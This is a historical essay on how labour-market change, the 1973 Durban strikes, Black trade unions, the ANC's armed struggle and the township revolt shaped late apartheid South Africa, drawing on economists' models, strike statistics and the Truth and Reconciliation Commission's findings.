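The economist Martine Mariotti (2009), in *Labor Markets in South Africa During Apartheid*, argues that labor market pressure was breaking up workplace apartheid by the late 1960s and early 1970s, before the domestic unrest and foreign pressure usually credited. She attributes this to whites having become better educated and no longer wanting the semi-skilled jobs.

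Timm and Thobe set out her model, in which a factory uses unskilled, semi-skilled and skilled workers together. With the constants gathered into *k*, the wage of skilled workers relative to semi-skilled ones is:

w(skilled) / w(semi-skilled) = k × (M / S)^(1 − ρ)

Here M is the number of semi-skilled workers, S is the number of skilled workers, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when one kind of worker can more easily do the work of another. If ρ is 0.5 and a factory employs four times as many semi-skilled workers per skilled worker than before, the skilled workers' relative wage doubles. An equation of the same form gives the wage of semi-skilled workers relative to unskilled workers, which falls as M rises.

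A white machine operator therefore had good reason to keep Africans out of his grade. But a son who became an artisan or an engineer gained when Africans filled the grade below his, without either man having to change his mind about race.

Mariotti tested this with the 1970 and 1980 censuses and the Manpower Surveys. Among white Afrikaans speakers of working age in 1970, 68 percent of the oldest group had finished only eight or nine years of school, while 60 percent of the youngest group had finished ten years and another 29 percent had finished twelve. The share of whites in skilled work then rose from 16.7 percent in 1969 to 26.5 percent in 1985. White men in skilled jobs earned more than comparable men in semi-skilled ones, and this advantage did not shrink between 1970 and 1980, although more whites were competing for skilled work.

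She also ranked occupations on a scale from 17, for farm laborers, to 90, for judges. The average African's job rose from 27 to 31 during the 1970s. Schooling accounted for less than a fifth of the change for Africans, but for two-thirds of it for Afrikaans speakers. Africans rose mainly because jobs opened up, as one would expect if whites were vacating them.

The last step was to estimate the rank Africans would have reached if employers had rewarded their schooling as they did whites' schooling. Differences in schooling explained 76 percent of the gap in rank between whites and Africans in 1970 and 88 percent in 1980. Mariotti interprets the smaller unexplained share as a decline in discrimination at work. But the government also ran the schools, and it deliberately gave African children an inferior education. Whites could give up job reservation with little risk to themselves because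 so few Africans had the schooling to compete for the jobs whites now wanted.

Two censuses ten years apart cannot show whether the change came before or after the Durban strikes of 1973. The annual and biennial records are better evidence, and they support Mariotti on the early changes. African semi-skilled employment in the metal industry rose by two-thirds between 1969 and 1971, and unions and employers opened another 10,000 metal jobs to Africans in 1972. Her explanation is less secure for the later steps, which protest may well have hastened. The metal industry opened its artisan grade only in 1978, and the government promised to repeal job reservation only in 1979, both after the strikes and the Soweto uprising.

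The same reasoning helps to explain why whites had wanted job reservation. *A theory of discriminatory institutions* (Choy, 2024) models Black workers as helping white workers by doing tasks that complement theirs, and harming them by competing for the use of machines and land. In 1932 about a third of Afrikaans-speaking whites were poor, and many were no more skilled than the Africans looking for the same work. By the 1970s nearly all whites had some skill and skilled labor was scarce, so they had less to fear from competition and more to gain from a larger workforce.

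### Better jobs without the vote

In 1979 the Wiehahn Commission, which also recommended legal recognition of African unions, advised the government to abolish job reservation. The government agreed, and Choy reports that it had removed most restrictions outside mining by 1984 and most of those in mining by 1988.

Whites kept full political control throughout. In 1978 Pik Botha, whom Giliomee calls the most reformist minister in the cabinet, ruled out sharing power with Africans "not now, not to-morrow, not in a hundred years".

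The economy's dependence on African workers thus brought them better jobs but not the vote. It is doubtful that even the first concessions on jobs resulted from leverage, since African workers had not forced them by withholding their labor. Employers had asked for the change, most whites stood to gain from it, and the government gave up a protection that fewer and fewer of its voters needed.

Whites who still did manual work had more reason. About 400,000 belonged to unions in the 1970s, half of them in the all-white South African Confederation of Labour. According to Africa Is a Country's *Working-class whiteness vs. the apartheid state*, the president of the white mineworkers' union told the Wiehahn Commission that if Africans gained labor rights, whites would become guest workers in their own country. The confederation's witnesses were the only ones to warn the commission that Africans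 would use labor rights to demand full citizenship.

Giliomee argues that the skill shortage also eventually affected politics through education. To raise productivity, the government expanded African schooling. In 1960, 717 Africans were in the top classes at school, and by the mid-1980s just over 50,000 were qualifying for university. Surveys found that Africans with more education were more discontented, and school students who had little hope of a suitable job led much of the township protest of the 1980s.

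### Why a trained worker was costlier to dismiss

Training also let workers demand more from employers. Unlike a firm that sacked a laborer, a firm that sacked a machine operator lost what it had spent on training him, and the machine stood idle or ran badly while his replacement learned. The state's industrial schools for Africans took about 13 weeks to train a factory worker, and a railway assistant needed about five years before he could take the test to become an artisan.

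Suppose that 100 workers strike for a 10 percent raise, that a new worker produces nothing while learning, and that a week of one worker's lost output costs the firm a week's wages. If the job takes one week to learn, replacing all the strikers costs 100 weekly wages, while the raise would cost 520 in the first year, so the firm sacks them. If it takes 13 weeks, replacing them costs 1,300 weekly wages, as much as the raise would cost over two and a half years, and a firm that cannot go long without output may well grant the raise.

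Lost output usually costs a firm more than the wages of the people who would have produced it, especially where machines are expensive. Fourie and Mariotti argue that job reservation made semi-skilled workers scarce, which led manufacturers to invest too heavily in machinery. Those machines did some of the work Africans might otherwise have done, but they also made each remaining operator's absence more expensive.

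This advantage had limits, partly because employers had dealt with the shortage by dividing the trades into simpler jobs instead of apprenticing Africans. Crankshaw thinks they did this as part of a compromise with the white unions and the state. Dividing the trades left most trained Africans with jobs that a newcomer could learn in weeks or months. An operator was harder to replace than a laborer but much easier than an artisan, and a firm could usually manage without any one operator.

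## The Durban strikes and independent Black unions, 1973 to 1987

When employers began training African operators in large numbers, few of those workers belonged to a union. African unions had about 150,000 members in 1945, but government harassment then weakened them. *The Durban Strikes 1973* (Turner, 1974) gives their membership as 16,040 in 1969, while *Trade union rights*, a later news report, gives it as about 40,000 in 1970. African workers had no legal right to strike, and probably no more than 2,000 a year went on strike from 1962 to 1968.

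They had reason to be careful. In 1946, 74,000 African miners struck for higher pay. Police arrested the leaders at every mine involved and surrounded the compounds where the miners lived, and at one mine the authorities drove the men underground at bayonet point. The strike was over within four days, with nine men dead and more than 1,200 injured.

Richard Turner taught politics at the University of Natal in Durban. In February 1973 the government banned him, which made it illegal for him to continue his study of that year's strikes. The first edition of the resulting book left out his name.

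### Durban, January to March 1973

At three in the morning on January 9, 1973, a group of workers at the Coronation Brick and Tile Company, on the northern edge of Durban, woke the others in the company's compound and told them to go to the football stadium instead of to work. Nearly 2,000 men, the entire African workforce, stopped work that day. They demanded a minimum wage of R20 a week, up from R8.97, and soon raised the demand to R30.

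The day before, management had put out a notice that blamed communist agitators for the talk of a strike and promised to punish the ringleaders severely. The acting general manager then said he could not negotiate with 1,500 men on a football field and told them to elect a committee. One of them said, "We don't need a committee," and the men refused to elect one because anyone they chose would have looked like a ringleader.

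Turner found the same refusal at many of the later strikes, and also gives a legal reason for it. Striking was a crime, and workers who chose representatives and presented formal demands were plainly on strike. Those who had only stopped work and were waiting for the employer to speak could hope that they were not legally on strike.

The Zulu paramount chief, Goodwill Zwelithini, persuaded the Coronation men to go back to work while he negotiated for them, but he never met the directors. The men turned down a raise of R1.50 and a day later accepted R2.07. Company officials took the second offer from plant to plant under police escort, so that the men could not reject it together on the football field.

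Newspapers reported all this under banner headlines, and smaller strikes had already begun. At T. W. Beckett, a tea-packing firm, managers sacked everyone who would not return to work. About 100 people stayed out, and two weeks later the firm granted the R3 they had asked for. On January 25 workers walked out of a mill owned by the Frame Group, a large textile company, and those at its other mills nearby soon joined them. Strikers usually stayed near the factory gates, where people in neighboring factories could see them. On February 5 the city's own workers began to strike. Rubbish piled up, graves went undug, and food sat in railway trucks at the market. Two days later about 30,000 people were on strike, but most had gone back to work by the end of that week.

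| Strikers | Weekly pay before | Demand | Raise won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronation Brick and Tile, about 2,000 | R8.97 minimum | R20, later R30 | R2.07 |
| Frame Group mills at New Germany, about 6,000 | R5 to R9, by the workers' account | R20 | R1.75 to R3 |
| City of Durban, about 16,000 | R13 on average | R10 more | R2 |

The strikes probably affected more than 150 firms. Geoffrey Wood's *The 1973 Durban strikes* (1992) puts the number of strikers at more than 60,000, while South African History Online puts it at close to 100,000 by the end of March, or about half of Durban's African workers. Most won raises of between R1.50 and R2.50 a week, and many firms that had no strike raised wages too. Prices in Durban had risen 7 percent in a year, so the raises of 15 percent for city workers and 23 percent for brickmakers were real gains. Even so, most of the workers Turner's team interviewed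 earned no more than R18 a week, the "Poverty Datum Line" that researchers used for a family's bare needs.

### Why employers gave ground

Police with batons, tear gas and rifles stood by at many of the strikes but made few arrests. On February 6 they arrested 106 city workers who were marching near the center of town. A court fined them R30 each, with R25 suspended. The officer in charge told a reporter that the police had "nothing whatsoever against people demanding higher wages" as long as they kept within the law, and then listed striking among the offenses. Turner thinks the police had orders from above to hold back, and that large-scale arrests would almost certainly have made the situation very dangerous. In 1946 the police could arrest known leaders and seal off the compounds, but in Durban they had no leaders to arrest, and most of the strikers went home at night to the townships.

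Many strikers were also harder to replace than the miners had been. At one of Durban's largest textile mills, only 11 percent of the weekly-paid workers were unskilled. Three-quarters were machine operators, weavers and similar workers, who needed up to a month's training and several months' practice to reach full output. A single mill might have replaced them, but not easily while other mills needed the same people. Helen Suzman told Parliament that year that the more an African moved into skilled and semi-skilled work, "the more irreplaceable he is". Some employers looked for substitutes anyway. A ship repairer considered using convicts to paint hulls, and white volunteers unloaded 80 railway trucks of produce at the market.

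The raises were affordable, too. Twelve of the firms Turner's team interviewed said the increases would not hurt their long-term profits, and six said they would. In 1946, the gold mines had much less room to raise wages because they sold their gold at a fixed price.

It probably helped that most of the employers were not allies of the government. Natal was the one province where the National Party struggled to win over white voters, and the party's newspaper there blamed the strikes on the "shocking wages" that local industrialists paid.

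Employers made concessions, but few really negotiated. The Durban Chamber of Commerce advised members to decide on a figure, stand by it and "not attempt to bargain". Many firms dismissed their whole workforce and invited everyone to reapply at the new rate. Nearly all the strikers returned within days for much less than they had asked. Turner thinks this was mainly because they had no savings. One employer told his workers, "If you could strike for a month, you would be alright," and they went back even though he offered them nothing.

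Turner's interviewers asked 95 African workers what had given people the idea that a strike would help. One answered that if the whole firm went out, "we can't all be fired at once". A tea-maker earning R10.45 a week said that "employers are employers because of workers". In 1971-72, before the strikes, the sociologist Lawrence Schlemmer surveyed 350 African men in Durban and found that nearly half had some sense of Black labor's potential strength, but only about a tenth connected it with strikes or political action. After the strikes, 70 percent of Turner's respondents expected workers to strike again if they were dissatisfied. His interviewers found people on buses and at a workers' benefit society, so the sample probably leans toward bolder workers. Almost all the respondents said the aim had been higher wages, and none mentioned the vote.

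### From committees to the Wiehahn Commission

The government first responded by offering Africans alternatives to unions, as it had done before. A 1953 law provided for "works committees" of elected workers in each factory, and the minister of labor hoped that if these succeeded, African unions would "die a natural death". Sambureni reports in *Reforming Apartheid's Industrial Relations System* that only 24 such committees existed nationwide by 1973. That year the government gave Africans a narrow right to strike, subject to long delays and many exceptions, and created "liaison committees", on which the employer could appoint the chair and half the members.

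Employers much preferred the liaison committees. They had set up 773 by the end of 1973 and 2,503 by 1977, compared with 301 works committees. From 1977 liaison committees could negotiate wages, but two years later none had concluded an agreement.

The legal right to strike gave Black workers little protection. Geoffrey Wood's *Strikes and Stayaways in Relation to Political Developments in South Africa* (1989) describes their first legal strike, at the Armourplate glass factory in the mid-1970s. The firm dismissed the strikers, who faced criminal charges within hours of forming a picket line.

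Union organizers used the works committees because workers elected all of the members. *We feel that our strength is on the factory floor* (Lichtenstein, 2020) describes how militant workers could take over a committee and run it as a committee of shop stewards, a union's elected representatives inside a factory. The Transvaal Chamber of Industries, an employers' body, complained that works committees were "even more powerful than Trade Unions".

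In 1977, the government appointed a commission under Nicholas Wiehahn, a professor of labor relations. On May 1, 1979, the Wiehahn Commission advised the government to let all African workers join registered unions. Those unions could then sit on the industrial councils, where white unions and employers set wages for whole industries. The government accepted the main recommendations and changed the law that year.

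Historians disagree about why it did so. Employers had asked for something similar before the Durban strikes. In September 1972 the national association of chambers of commerce called on the government to let Africans take part in unions "in some manner". The minister refused, and in 1974 he was still threatening to void any agreement between an employer and an African union. Between then and 1979 the committees failed to satisfy workers, and strikes continued. At least 30,000 Africans a year were involved in disputes from 1973 to 1976. After the Soweto uprising, 300,000 workers in Johannesburg and 200,000 in the Cape Peninsula stayed away from work in August and September 1976. The historian Philip Bonner, whom Sambureni quotes, thinks that officials feared strikes would become political as the schoolchildren of 1976 took factory jobs. Lipton also points to foreign pressure and the liberal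 press.

The case that strikes won this concession is therefore stronger than the case that they ended job reservation, which many whites had their own reasons to accept. It is much harder to say how much the government would have conceded without the Soweto uprising.

### Registration as a means of control

The government had concluded that it could not crush the new unions and hoped to control them by registering them. According to *Review repression of labour*, a news report from the 1980s, registered unions had to submit their constitutions and financial records to a state official and could not affiliate with a political group. Sambureni thinks the government also wanted to show foreign investors that apartheid in labor relations was over.

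Union leaders argued for years about whether to register. Registration would improve their bargaining position with employers, but some saw it as selling out to the apartheid state. Several unions refused, and between 1980 and 1982 the police detained many of their leaders and members. The Federation of South African Trade Unions (FOSATU), which a group of the new unions had founded in 1979, let its unions register, and the police mostly left them alone.

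FOSATU's unions accepted legal standing but tried to avoid the industrial councils. They had grown factory by factory, signing up workers, electing shop stewards and pressing the owner for an agreement under threat of a strike. The stewards reported back to members and raised their new complaints. On an industrial council, professional negotiators would have bargained for a whole industry, far from the people who could stop work. E. P. Drummond, who ran the steel employers' association, told the Wiehahn Commission that he would like some bargaining at both levels because "I can play the one off against the other". When an employer told the Natal branch of the sweet workers' union to join its industrial council, the branch answered that "our strength is on the factory floor".

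The unions also gained from the new Industrial Court, which for a time forced employers to bargain in good faith.

By 1978 African unions had about 100,000 members. In late 1985 FOSATU's unions joined others to form COSATU. Two years later, COSATU's affiliates included the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), with 220,000 paid-up members, and the metalworkers' union, with 136,000. Together, these two unions were more than three times as large as the whole African union movement had been in 1978.

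Strikes also multiplied. Officials had recorded 33 strikes by 2,199 African workers in 1960. Geoffrey Wood gives 389 strikes and about 240,000 strikers for 1985, and 793 strikes and 424,000 strikers for 1986. The average strike in 1986 lasted 3.1 days, which comes to roughly 1.3 million working days lost that year.

In the 1970s, strikes generally became less common when Black unemployment rose, as one would expect if people feared for their jobs. From 1985 to 1987, both rose together. Wood attributes the change largely to politics. The government was closing off other kinds of protest, and people expressed their anger through strikes instead.

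### Political stayaways

In a stayaway, workers in many industries stay home at the same time to make a political demand. Residents and students had organized the stayaways of 1976. The FOSATU unions were wary of stayaways because many unions of the 1950s had tied themselves to political movements without first building strong organizations of their own, and had collapsed with those movements after Sharpeville.

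The main unions changed course in 1984 and 1985. They joined student groups in a two-day stayaway in the Transvaal in November 1984, and union leaders called another the following May when Andries Raditsela, a chemical workers' leader, died shortly after the police released him from detention. The states of emergency then left COSATU as one of the few national organizations able to call stayaways. But a protest it called for June 14, 1986 failed while the police were detaining large numbers of its officials.

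On May 5 and 6, 1987, as whites voted in a general election, at least half a million workers stayed home each day. In Port Elizabeth and nearby Uitenhage, 98 or 99 percent of Black workers did. COSATU also adopted the Freedom Charter, the ANC's 1955 statement of aims. Registration was supposed to prevent this kind of political commitment. COSATU helped organize further stayaways in June 1988, against a bill to restrict strikes, and in September 1989, against another election without African voters.

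Stayaways suited people without savings because each worker lost only a day or two of pay, and employers could hardly dismiss so many workers at once. But because stayaways were so short, employers and the government could usually wait for them to end.

### The 1987 mineworkers' strike

In 1987 several unions held out much longer. Black railway workers struck for about three months, mainly over racist treatment and in solidarity with one another. The state railways fired 16,000 of them and tried to run the trains with unskilled whites, but eventually rehired them all and met many of their demands. According to Wood, the railways backed down mainly because many of the strikers had skills their replacements lacked.

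The miners were a harder test, because the country's export earnings depended on gold and most Black miners still did work that others could learn quickly. In 1985 the NUM, under Cyril Ramaphosa, called off a strike within days, after the owners ordered 5,000 men fired. In 1987 it asked for a 30 percent raise, later lowered to 27. The Chamber of Mines offered between 15 and 23.4 percent.

The strike began on the night of August 9. According to *NUM strengthened by strike*, a news report from later that year, some 340,000 miners took part, about 65 percent of the Black workforce on the gold and coal mines and 120,000 more than the union's membership. Other counts range from 300,000 to 360,000. The strike affected forty-seven mines. At several of them, security guards used tear gas, clubs or rubber bullets to force men underground, and police arrested or detained more than 300 people. The NUM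 counted eleven dead, according to South African History Online's *The National Union of Mineworkers start South Africa's longest wage strike*.

In the third week the owners offered better benefits but no further wage increase. The strikers voted the offer down, and the Anglo American Corporation, the largest mining company, began dismissing them by the thousand. Time magazine reported 45,000 dismissals, with another 16,000 due within days, and Wood estimates 60,000. On August 30 the union called its members back to work. It had won holiday pay, higher death benefits and the return of about 40,000 dismissed men, but no wage increase beyond the original offer.

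The strike cost the owners about R250 million in lost revenue, far more than the raise would have cost them. They seem to have been willing to accept this loss to weaken the union before it grew stronger. The miners lost about half as much in wages, but they could afford it less. The Christian Science Monitor's *Striking miners' retreat deals setback to black activism in S. Africa* notes that many Black workers supported five or six relatives and that Black unemployment was above 50 percent in some areas.

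The owners, though, could hold out almost indefinitely. Gold left in the ground does not spoil, and a company can dig and sell it the next year, whereas Durban could not go long without moving its food and rubbish. The owners may also have prepared for the strike. The Marxist Workers Party's *Could the mineworkers have won?*, written by socialists who wanted the NUM to fight harder, complains that miners had worked overtime for months beforehand, building up stockpiles that helped the companies hold out. The account is partisan and gives no figures.

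The companies could not have replaced 340,000 strikers at once, but they only needed to replace the men they dismissed, about one in seven or eight. Recruiters could find that many in the homelands and neighboring countries, so each man still on strike had to consider that he might be dismissed next. A miner who lost his job also lost his bed in the company hostel. In 1985, one mine had promptly sent 300 dismissed strikers home.

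Some shafts earned so little that the owners could do without them. Anglo American threatened to close one such shaft at its Vaal Reefs mine. The Mail & Guardian's *7 000 miners face sacking* (1987) describes about 3,000 men lining up there for their final pay.

The seven companies in the Chamber also held to one offer. In earlier disputes, Anglo American had paid more than the other companies, which gave the union a way to divide the Chamber. Emerson's point about combining applies to employers as well as workers, and seven companies can keep an agreement more easily than 340,000 men with families to feed.

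Both sides came away with some respect for the other. Bobby Godsell, who handled labor relations for Anglo American, spoke of their "inevitable interdependence" and called it a real achievement to keep so many people on strike for three weeks. The far right was pressing the government to curb the unions, but officials said privately that they did not intend to revoke Black workers' right to organize and strike.

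## The armed struggle and its military effect, 1961 to 1990

While Black workers inside South Africa were rebuilding their unions in the 1970s, the ANC's exiled leaders were trying to start a guerrilla war. Their armed wing, MK, had been much more closely tied to the strike movement when it began. *Violence, Political Strategy and the Turn to Guerrilla Warfare* (Stevens, 2021) draws on trial records, memoirs and interviews to show that the ANC and its allies first accepted violence mainly as a way to help strikes and other mass campaigns succeed.

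As early as the miners' strike of 1946, Walter Sisulu and other young ANC leaders thought they could guarantee a general strike in Johannesburg by blowing up the railway line that brought Black workers into the city, but Sisulu could not get explosives. After the Sharpeville killings of 1960 and the ban on the ANC, its leaders worried that people would soon be too frightened to answer a strike call. In June 1961 Nelson Mandela proposed a turn to violence. The ANC's president, Albert Lutuli, objected, and they agreed as a compromise that Mandela could form a separate body to carry out acts of violence while the ANC itself continued its peaceful campaigns.

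People left those meetings with different ideas of what they had approved. Moses Kotane, who led the Communist Party, wanted to be able to put up barriers during a strike to stop buses taking people to work. Rowley Arenstein, another participant, remembered talk of burning down the factory of an employer who broke a strike. Mandela was already reading about guerrilla wars in China, Cuba and Palestine and planning to fight one.

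MK announced itself on December 16, 1961, by bombing targets such as empty government offices. Kotane asked one of the saboteurs why they did "stupid things like this", and Lutuli argued that sabotage should only support strikes and similar campaigns, but the other leaders overruled him. The *TRC Final Report*, from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission set up after apartheid to investigate political violence, puts the number of MK actions from 1961 to 1963 at about 190, nearly all against installations.

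The government responded with detention without charge, widespread torture and far more money for the police and army. Meanwhile, MK took people away from other work by sending hundreds of activists abroad for military training in 1962 and 1963, including some from the ANC's trade union ally. Mandela later wrote that MK had "drained the political organisations of their enthusiastic and experienced men". This left fewer people to organize strikes, even though leaders had agreed to violence to make strikes easier to organize.

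By 1963 they also disagreed about how MK could win. Mandela had concluded from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, and from talks with an Algerian negotiator, that MK could wear the government down until it agreed to negotiate, without having to defeat the army. Govan Mbeki and Joe Slovo drew up a more ambitious plan, Operation Mayibuye, under which four groups of trained guerrillas would land in the countryside and set off a general uprising. Bram Fischer, the Communist Party's chairman, thought it "an entirely unrealistic brainchild of some youthful and adventurous imagination". On July 11, 1963, party leaders were meeting to argue about the plan again when police raided MK's headquarters in Rivonia, a suburb of Johannesburg. A court later sentenced Mandela, whom the police had caught a year before the raid, and most of MK's high command to life in prison.

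MK carried out no significant attack inside South Africa from 1964 to 1975. By 1965, between 500 and 800 MK recruits who had gone abroad for training could not get home, which South African History Online's *Umkhonto weSizwe (MK) timeline 1961-1990* attributes to the hostile white-led states around South Africa. In 1967 and 1968 some of these men tried to open a route through white-ruled Rhodesia alongside Zimbabwean guerrillas, and failed. In 1972 the ANC tried to land 50 men by sea, but the ship broke down. By 1974, according to Barrell's *You only win once*, almost the entire ANC was in exile or in jail. The Durban strikers of 1973 therefore won their raises when MK was unable to help them or frighten their employers.

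### Armed propaganda and people's war

The Soweto uprising of 1976 gave MK a new generation of soldiers. Several thousand young people went into exile, and most of those who joined a movement chose the ANC, which could offer training and weapons. MK resumed its attacks that year. Its commanders hoped, as Che Guevara had taught, that a small armed group could set off a much wider revolt, but none followed.

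In 1978 and 1979 the ANC and the Communist Party reviewed their strategy, a process described in detail in Howard Barrell's *The Turn to the Masses*. They decided to build up political organizations inside the country first and to use attacks as "armed propaganda" in the meantime. They reasoned that news of a bomb at a police station mattered more than the damage, because township residents would learn that the ANC was still alive and could hit back, and more of them would dare to organize. Barrell, a former ANC member who wrote his Oxford thesis on the movement's strategy, thinks the new term was partly a way of making a virtue of military weakness.

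The ANC still expected a larger "people's war" to follow, an idea that *You Are a Political Soldier* (Lundeberg 2019) traces to Mao and the North Vietnamese. Ordinary residents would take up arms, and the main targets would shift from railway lines and power stations to the police and army. One plan was to give activists a crash course in a neighboring country and send them home to fight before the police noticed they were gone, but the ANC hardly developed it. Its leaders also decided in 1980, and again in 1982, to smuggle in large stocks of small arms in case of another uprising, but the ANC had not done so when the townships rose in 1984.

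### Sasol and Koeberg

MK's best-known successes were attacks on energy plants. South Africa had plenty of coal but had to import its oil, so the state company Sasol made motor fuel from coal. In mid-1980 MK's Special Operations Unit hit two Sasol plants and the Natref refinery. South African special forces retaliated in January 1981 with a night raid on the unit's compound at Matola, in Mozambique. They killed the unit's commander, Montso Mokgabudi, and several of the young officers who had carried out the attacks.

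In December 1982 MK bombed Koeberg, a nearly complete nuclear power station near Cape Town. *Review armed struggle*, a news report on that year's attacks, describes the damage as extensive and counts this as the fifth successful attack on an energy installation in six months, after attacks on three fuel depots and an oil pumping station. MK did not keep up this pace. It fired rockets at Sasol's Secunda plant in November 1985, but police said they missed, according to a later report of the same title. That year MK also attacked companies in dispute with unions, which resembled what Arenstein remembered from 1961.

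A few saboteurs could do as much damage as thousands of strikers. But because there were so few saboteurs, the government could cripple a unit in one night, as it did at Matola. By contrast, when police detained union leaders in the 1980s, hundreds of thousands of members were still working in the mines and factories and could walk out.

### Attacks, losses and the size of the army

The Commission took its later figures from police records, which it considered reliable because officers had compiled them for their own use. Members of the security forces had staged some of the attacks to discredit the ANC, and the Commission left out those it knew of.

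| Period | MK attacks |
|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | about 190 |
| 1964–1975 | none of significance |
| 1976–1984 | about 265, including 44 in 1984 |
| 1985 | 136 |
| 1986 | 228 |
| 1987 | 242 |
| 1988 | 300 |
| 1989 | 216 |
| January–May 1990 | about 80 |

Even in 1988, its busiest year, MK averaged less than one attack a day nationwide, and most of its attacks were small. *South Africa's armed forces*, a news report from the mid-1970s, puts the government's forces at about 265,000 men, excluding the police. Of these, 20,000 were professionals and 32,000 were conscripts in training, so most were reservists whom the government could call up. MK's total strength is harder to establish. One estimate for 1984 puts at least 6,000 guerrillas in training abroad, but it covers the ANC, the Pan Africanist Congress and the Namibian independence movement together.

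Barrell's *Conclusion* reports 634 attacks by MK guerrillas from 1976 to 1986. Over the same period the security forces killed or captured 466 guerrillas, more than two for every three attacks. The guerrillas threw 163 hand grenades and lost 1,549 to the police. They used firearms in 82 incidents and lost 670 guns. Most crossed the border on short missions, and they rarely survived long inside the country. Barrell warns that these are police figures, but they fit what ANC strategists told him about their frustrations.

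The security forces lost very few people to MK. The Commission's chapter on *The Liberation Movements from 1960 to 1990* cites police statistics that guerrillas killed about 130 people from 1976 to 1986, about 30 of them members of the security forces. Crowds with stones and petrol bombs killed almost twice as many members of the security forces in the township unrest of 1984 to 1986, where Barrell puts the number at 58.

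The police may have understated their losses. According to the news report *Armed struggle*, the ANC said in 1987 that its fighters had recently killed 18 policemen and soldiers in two towns and that the press had reported only one of these deaths. Emergency regulations allowed the police to suppress such news. But even if MK had killed twice as many as the police admitted, the security forces would have lost only five or six people a year.

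### Civilian deaths and the camps

The other 100 or so people in the police count were civilians, 60 of them Black and 40 white. ANC policy was to avoid killing civilians. The ANC later blamed the deaths on poor reconnaissance, faulty equipment and guerrillas who misread the policy or acted in anger.

MK's deadliest attack was a car bomb outside the air force headquarters in Church Street, Pretoria, on May 20, 1983. It killed 21 people, including eleven air force employees and two of the bombers, and injured 217. The ANC defended it as an attack on a military target. In December 1985, Andrew Zondo, an MK member, put a bomb in a rubbish bin at a shopping center in Amanzimtoti, killing five people. The ANC did not defend this attack. Zondo was angry about a South African raid on Lesotho and knew he was breaking MK policy.

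From late 1985 MK also laid landmines in farming districts near the northern and eastern borders, where it hoped to hit army patrols. The ANC estimates that about 30 mines exploded and killed some 23 people, among them farmers' children and Black farm laborers. The ANC ended the campaign in 1987, largely because so many laborers were dying. The Commission credited the ANC for stopping but held it responsible for the deaths.

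MK's own members suffered too. In Angola the ANC's security department ran a detention camp known as Quatro, where guards beat and tortured people they suspected of spying. An ANC inquiry found in 1992 that some detainees had been held without trial for three to seven years, there or in other camps. In 1984 frustrated soldiers mutinied at two camps in Angola. At one, Pango, they killed seven staff, and the ANC executed seven mutineers after a tribunal. The ANC gave the Commission the names of 22 people its tribunals had ordered executed as enemy agents. The Commission found that torture was not ANC policy but was inexcusable.

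The fear of spies had some basis, because the police infiltrated MK, and its losses were heavy. In the late 1980s the ANC recalled Thami Zulu, who commanded its operations in Natal, after the police killed or captured many of the guerrillas he sent in through Swaziland. He died in November 1989, days after the ANC released him from detention, and a medical report attributed his death to poison. The Commission could not establish who poisoned him or whether he was an agent.

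### What MK achieved

In his thesis, *Conscripts to their age* (1993), Barrell judges that the armed struggle posed little military threat to the state and had clearly failed militarily by the mid-1980s. The record of attacks and losses supports him. He also thinks that the unions and other popular organizations, most of which had grown up independently of the ANC, challenged the government more seriously than MK did. Zunes, in *Non violent action against apartheid*, attributes the power of non-violent resistance to the government's dependence on its Black majority. Guerrillas had to fight the government militarily, where it was strongest.

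The harshest critics think MK did harm. *Umkhonto We Sizwe*, a paper on the armed struggle, argues that the ANC took up arms because it had failed to organize workers and the poor, and then fought with very little involvement from them. This criticism is fair for the 1960s, when MK took activists out of the unions. It is less convincing for the 1980s, when unions grew rapidly despite the ANC's preoccupation with war.

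Ronnie Kasrils, a senior MK commander, takes the opposite view in *How the armed struggle succeeded*, where he credits MK with helping to force the government to the negotiating table. Early in 1990, while Kasrils was in hiding from the police, Barrell asked him why the ANC had so much authority inside the country when its organization there was so weak. Kasrils replied that the ANC had dared to fight and that no other organization could match it, as Barrell recounts in The Conversation's *South Africa's armed struggle where the ANC's ineptitude was a virtue*.

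Barrell largely agrees with him about this. The Pan Africanist Congress also had an armed wing, but a police general credited it with only about ten attacks from 1976 to 1986. The ANC's losses added to its standing, since each funeral or trial of a guerrilla was evidence of its courage. Time's *South Africa* reports that by the early 1980s South African officers believed the ANC was stepping up its attacks to win international recognition. Prestige helps to explain why the government negotiated with the ANC rather than with a rival, but not why it negotiated at all.

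MK's supporters also say that it made white rule more expensive. That was true in the early 1960s, when the government spent heavily to suppress the sabotage campaign, but the spending also helped the government destroy the ANC inside the country. The case is weaker for later years, because South Africa already had 265,000 men in its armed forces around 1976, when MK had barely resumed its attacks, and the immediate reason for calling up more conscripts was the war in Angola.

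The timing does not support a military explanation either. MK's attacks fell by more than a quarter in 1989, the year after the ANC had to give up its Angolan camps, and the government lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990. Ministers may still have feared a larger war later.

The one practical result of Mandela's old idea that MK might bring the government to talks was that the ANC now had something to offer in return for concessions. On August 6, 1990, the ANC suspended the armed struggle in the Pretoria Minute, an agreement with the government. MK formally disbanded in December 1993, and many of its soldiers joined the new national army after the election.

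## Township revolt, boycotts and states of emergency, 1984 to 1989

While MK was sending small groups of guerrillas across the border, P. W. Botha, who had led the NP since 1978, was looking for allies outside the white electorate. His 1983 constitution, described in *South Africa: Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (International Commission of Jurists, 1988), added two chambers to Parliament. Whites kept the House of Assembly, Coloured voters elected a House of Representatives, and Indian voters elected a House of Delegates, but Africans, who made up 72 percent of the population, had no chamber. Each chamber handled its own group's affairs, while the president and cabinet handled anything that affected all the groups. An electoral college with a white majority chose the president.

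Activists launched the UDF in August 1983 to oppose this plan. Its affiliates were civic associations, youth congresses, women's groups, churches and some unions, about 700 in all by 1985. Each had its own leaders and local complaints, so the police could not shut the UDF down by arresting one committee. Most Coloured and Indian voters stayed away from the first elections to the new chambers in August 1984.

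Botha offered Africans in the towns elected local councils. The South African History Archive's *Against Black Local Authorities* describes the UDF's campaign against the council elections of late 1983. In the Vaal townships, south of Johannesburg, turnout was 14.7 percent of eligible voters, which was above the national average.

### Rent and the Vaal uprising

The councils had to pay for most township services themselves and had little to tax. Because the government regarded Africans in the towns as temporary workers, it had kept most of them from owning houses and had allowed few businesses in the townships. The councils therefore relied mainly on rent and the profits from municipal beerhalls.

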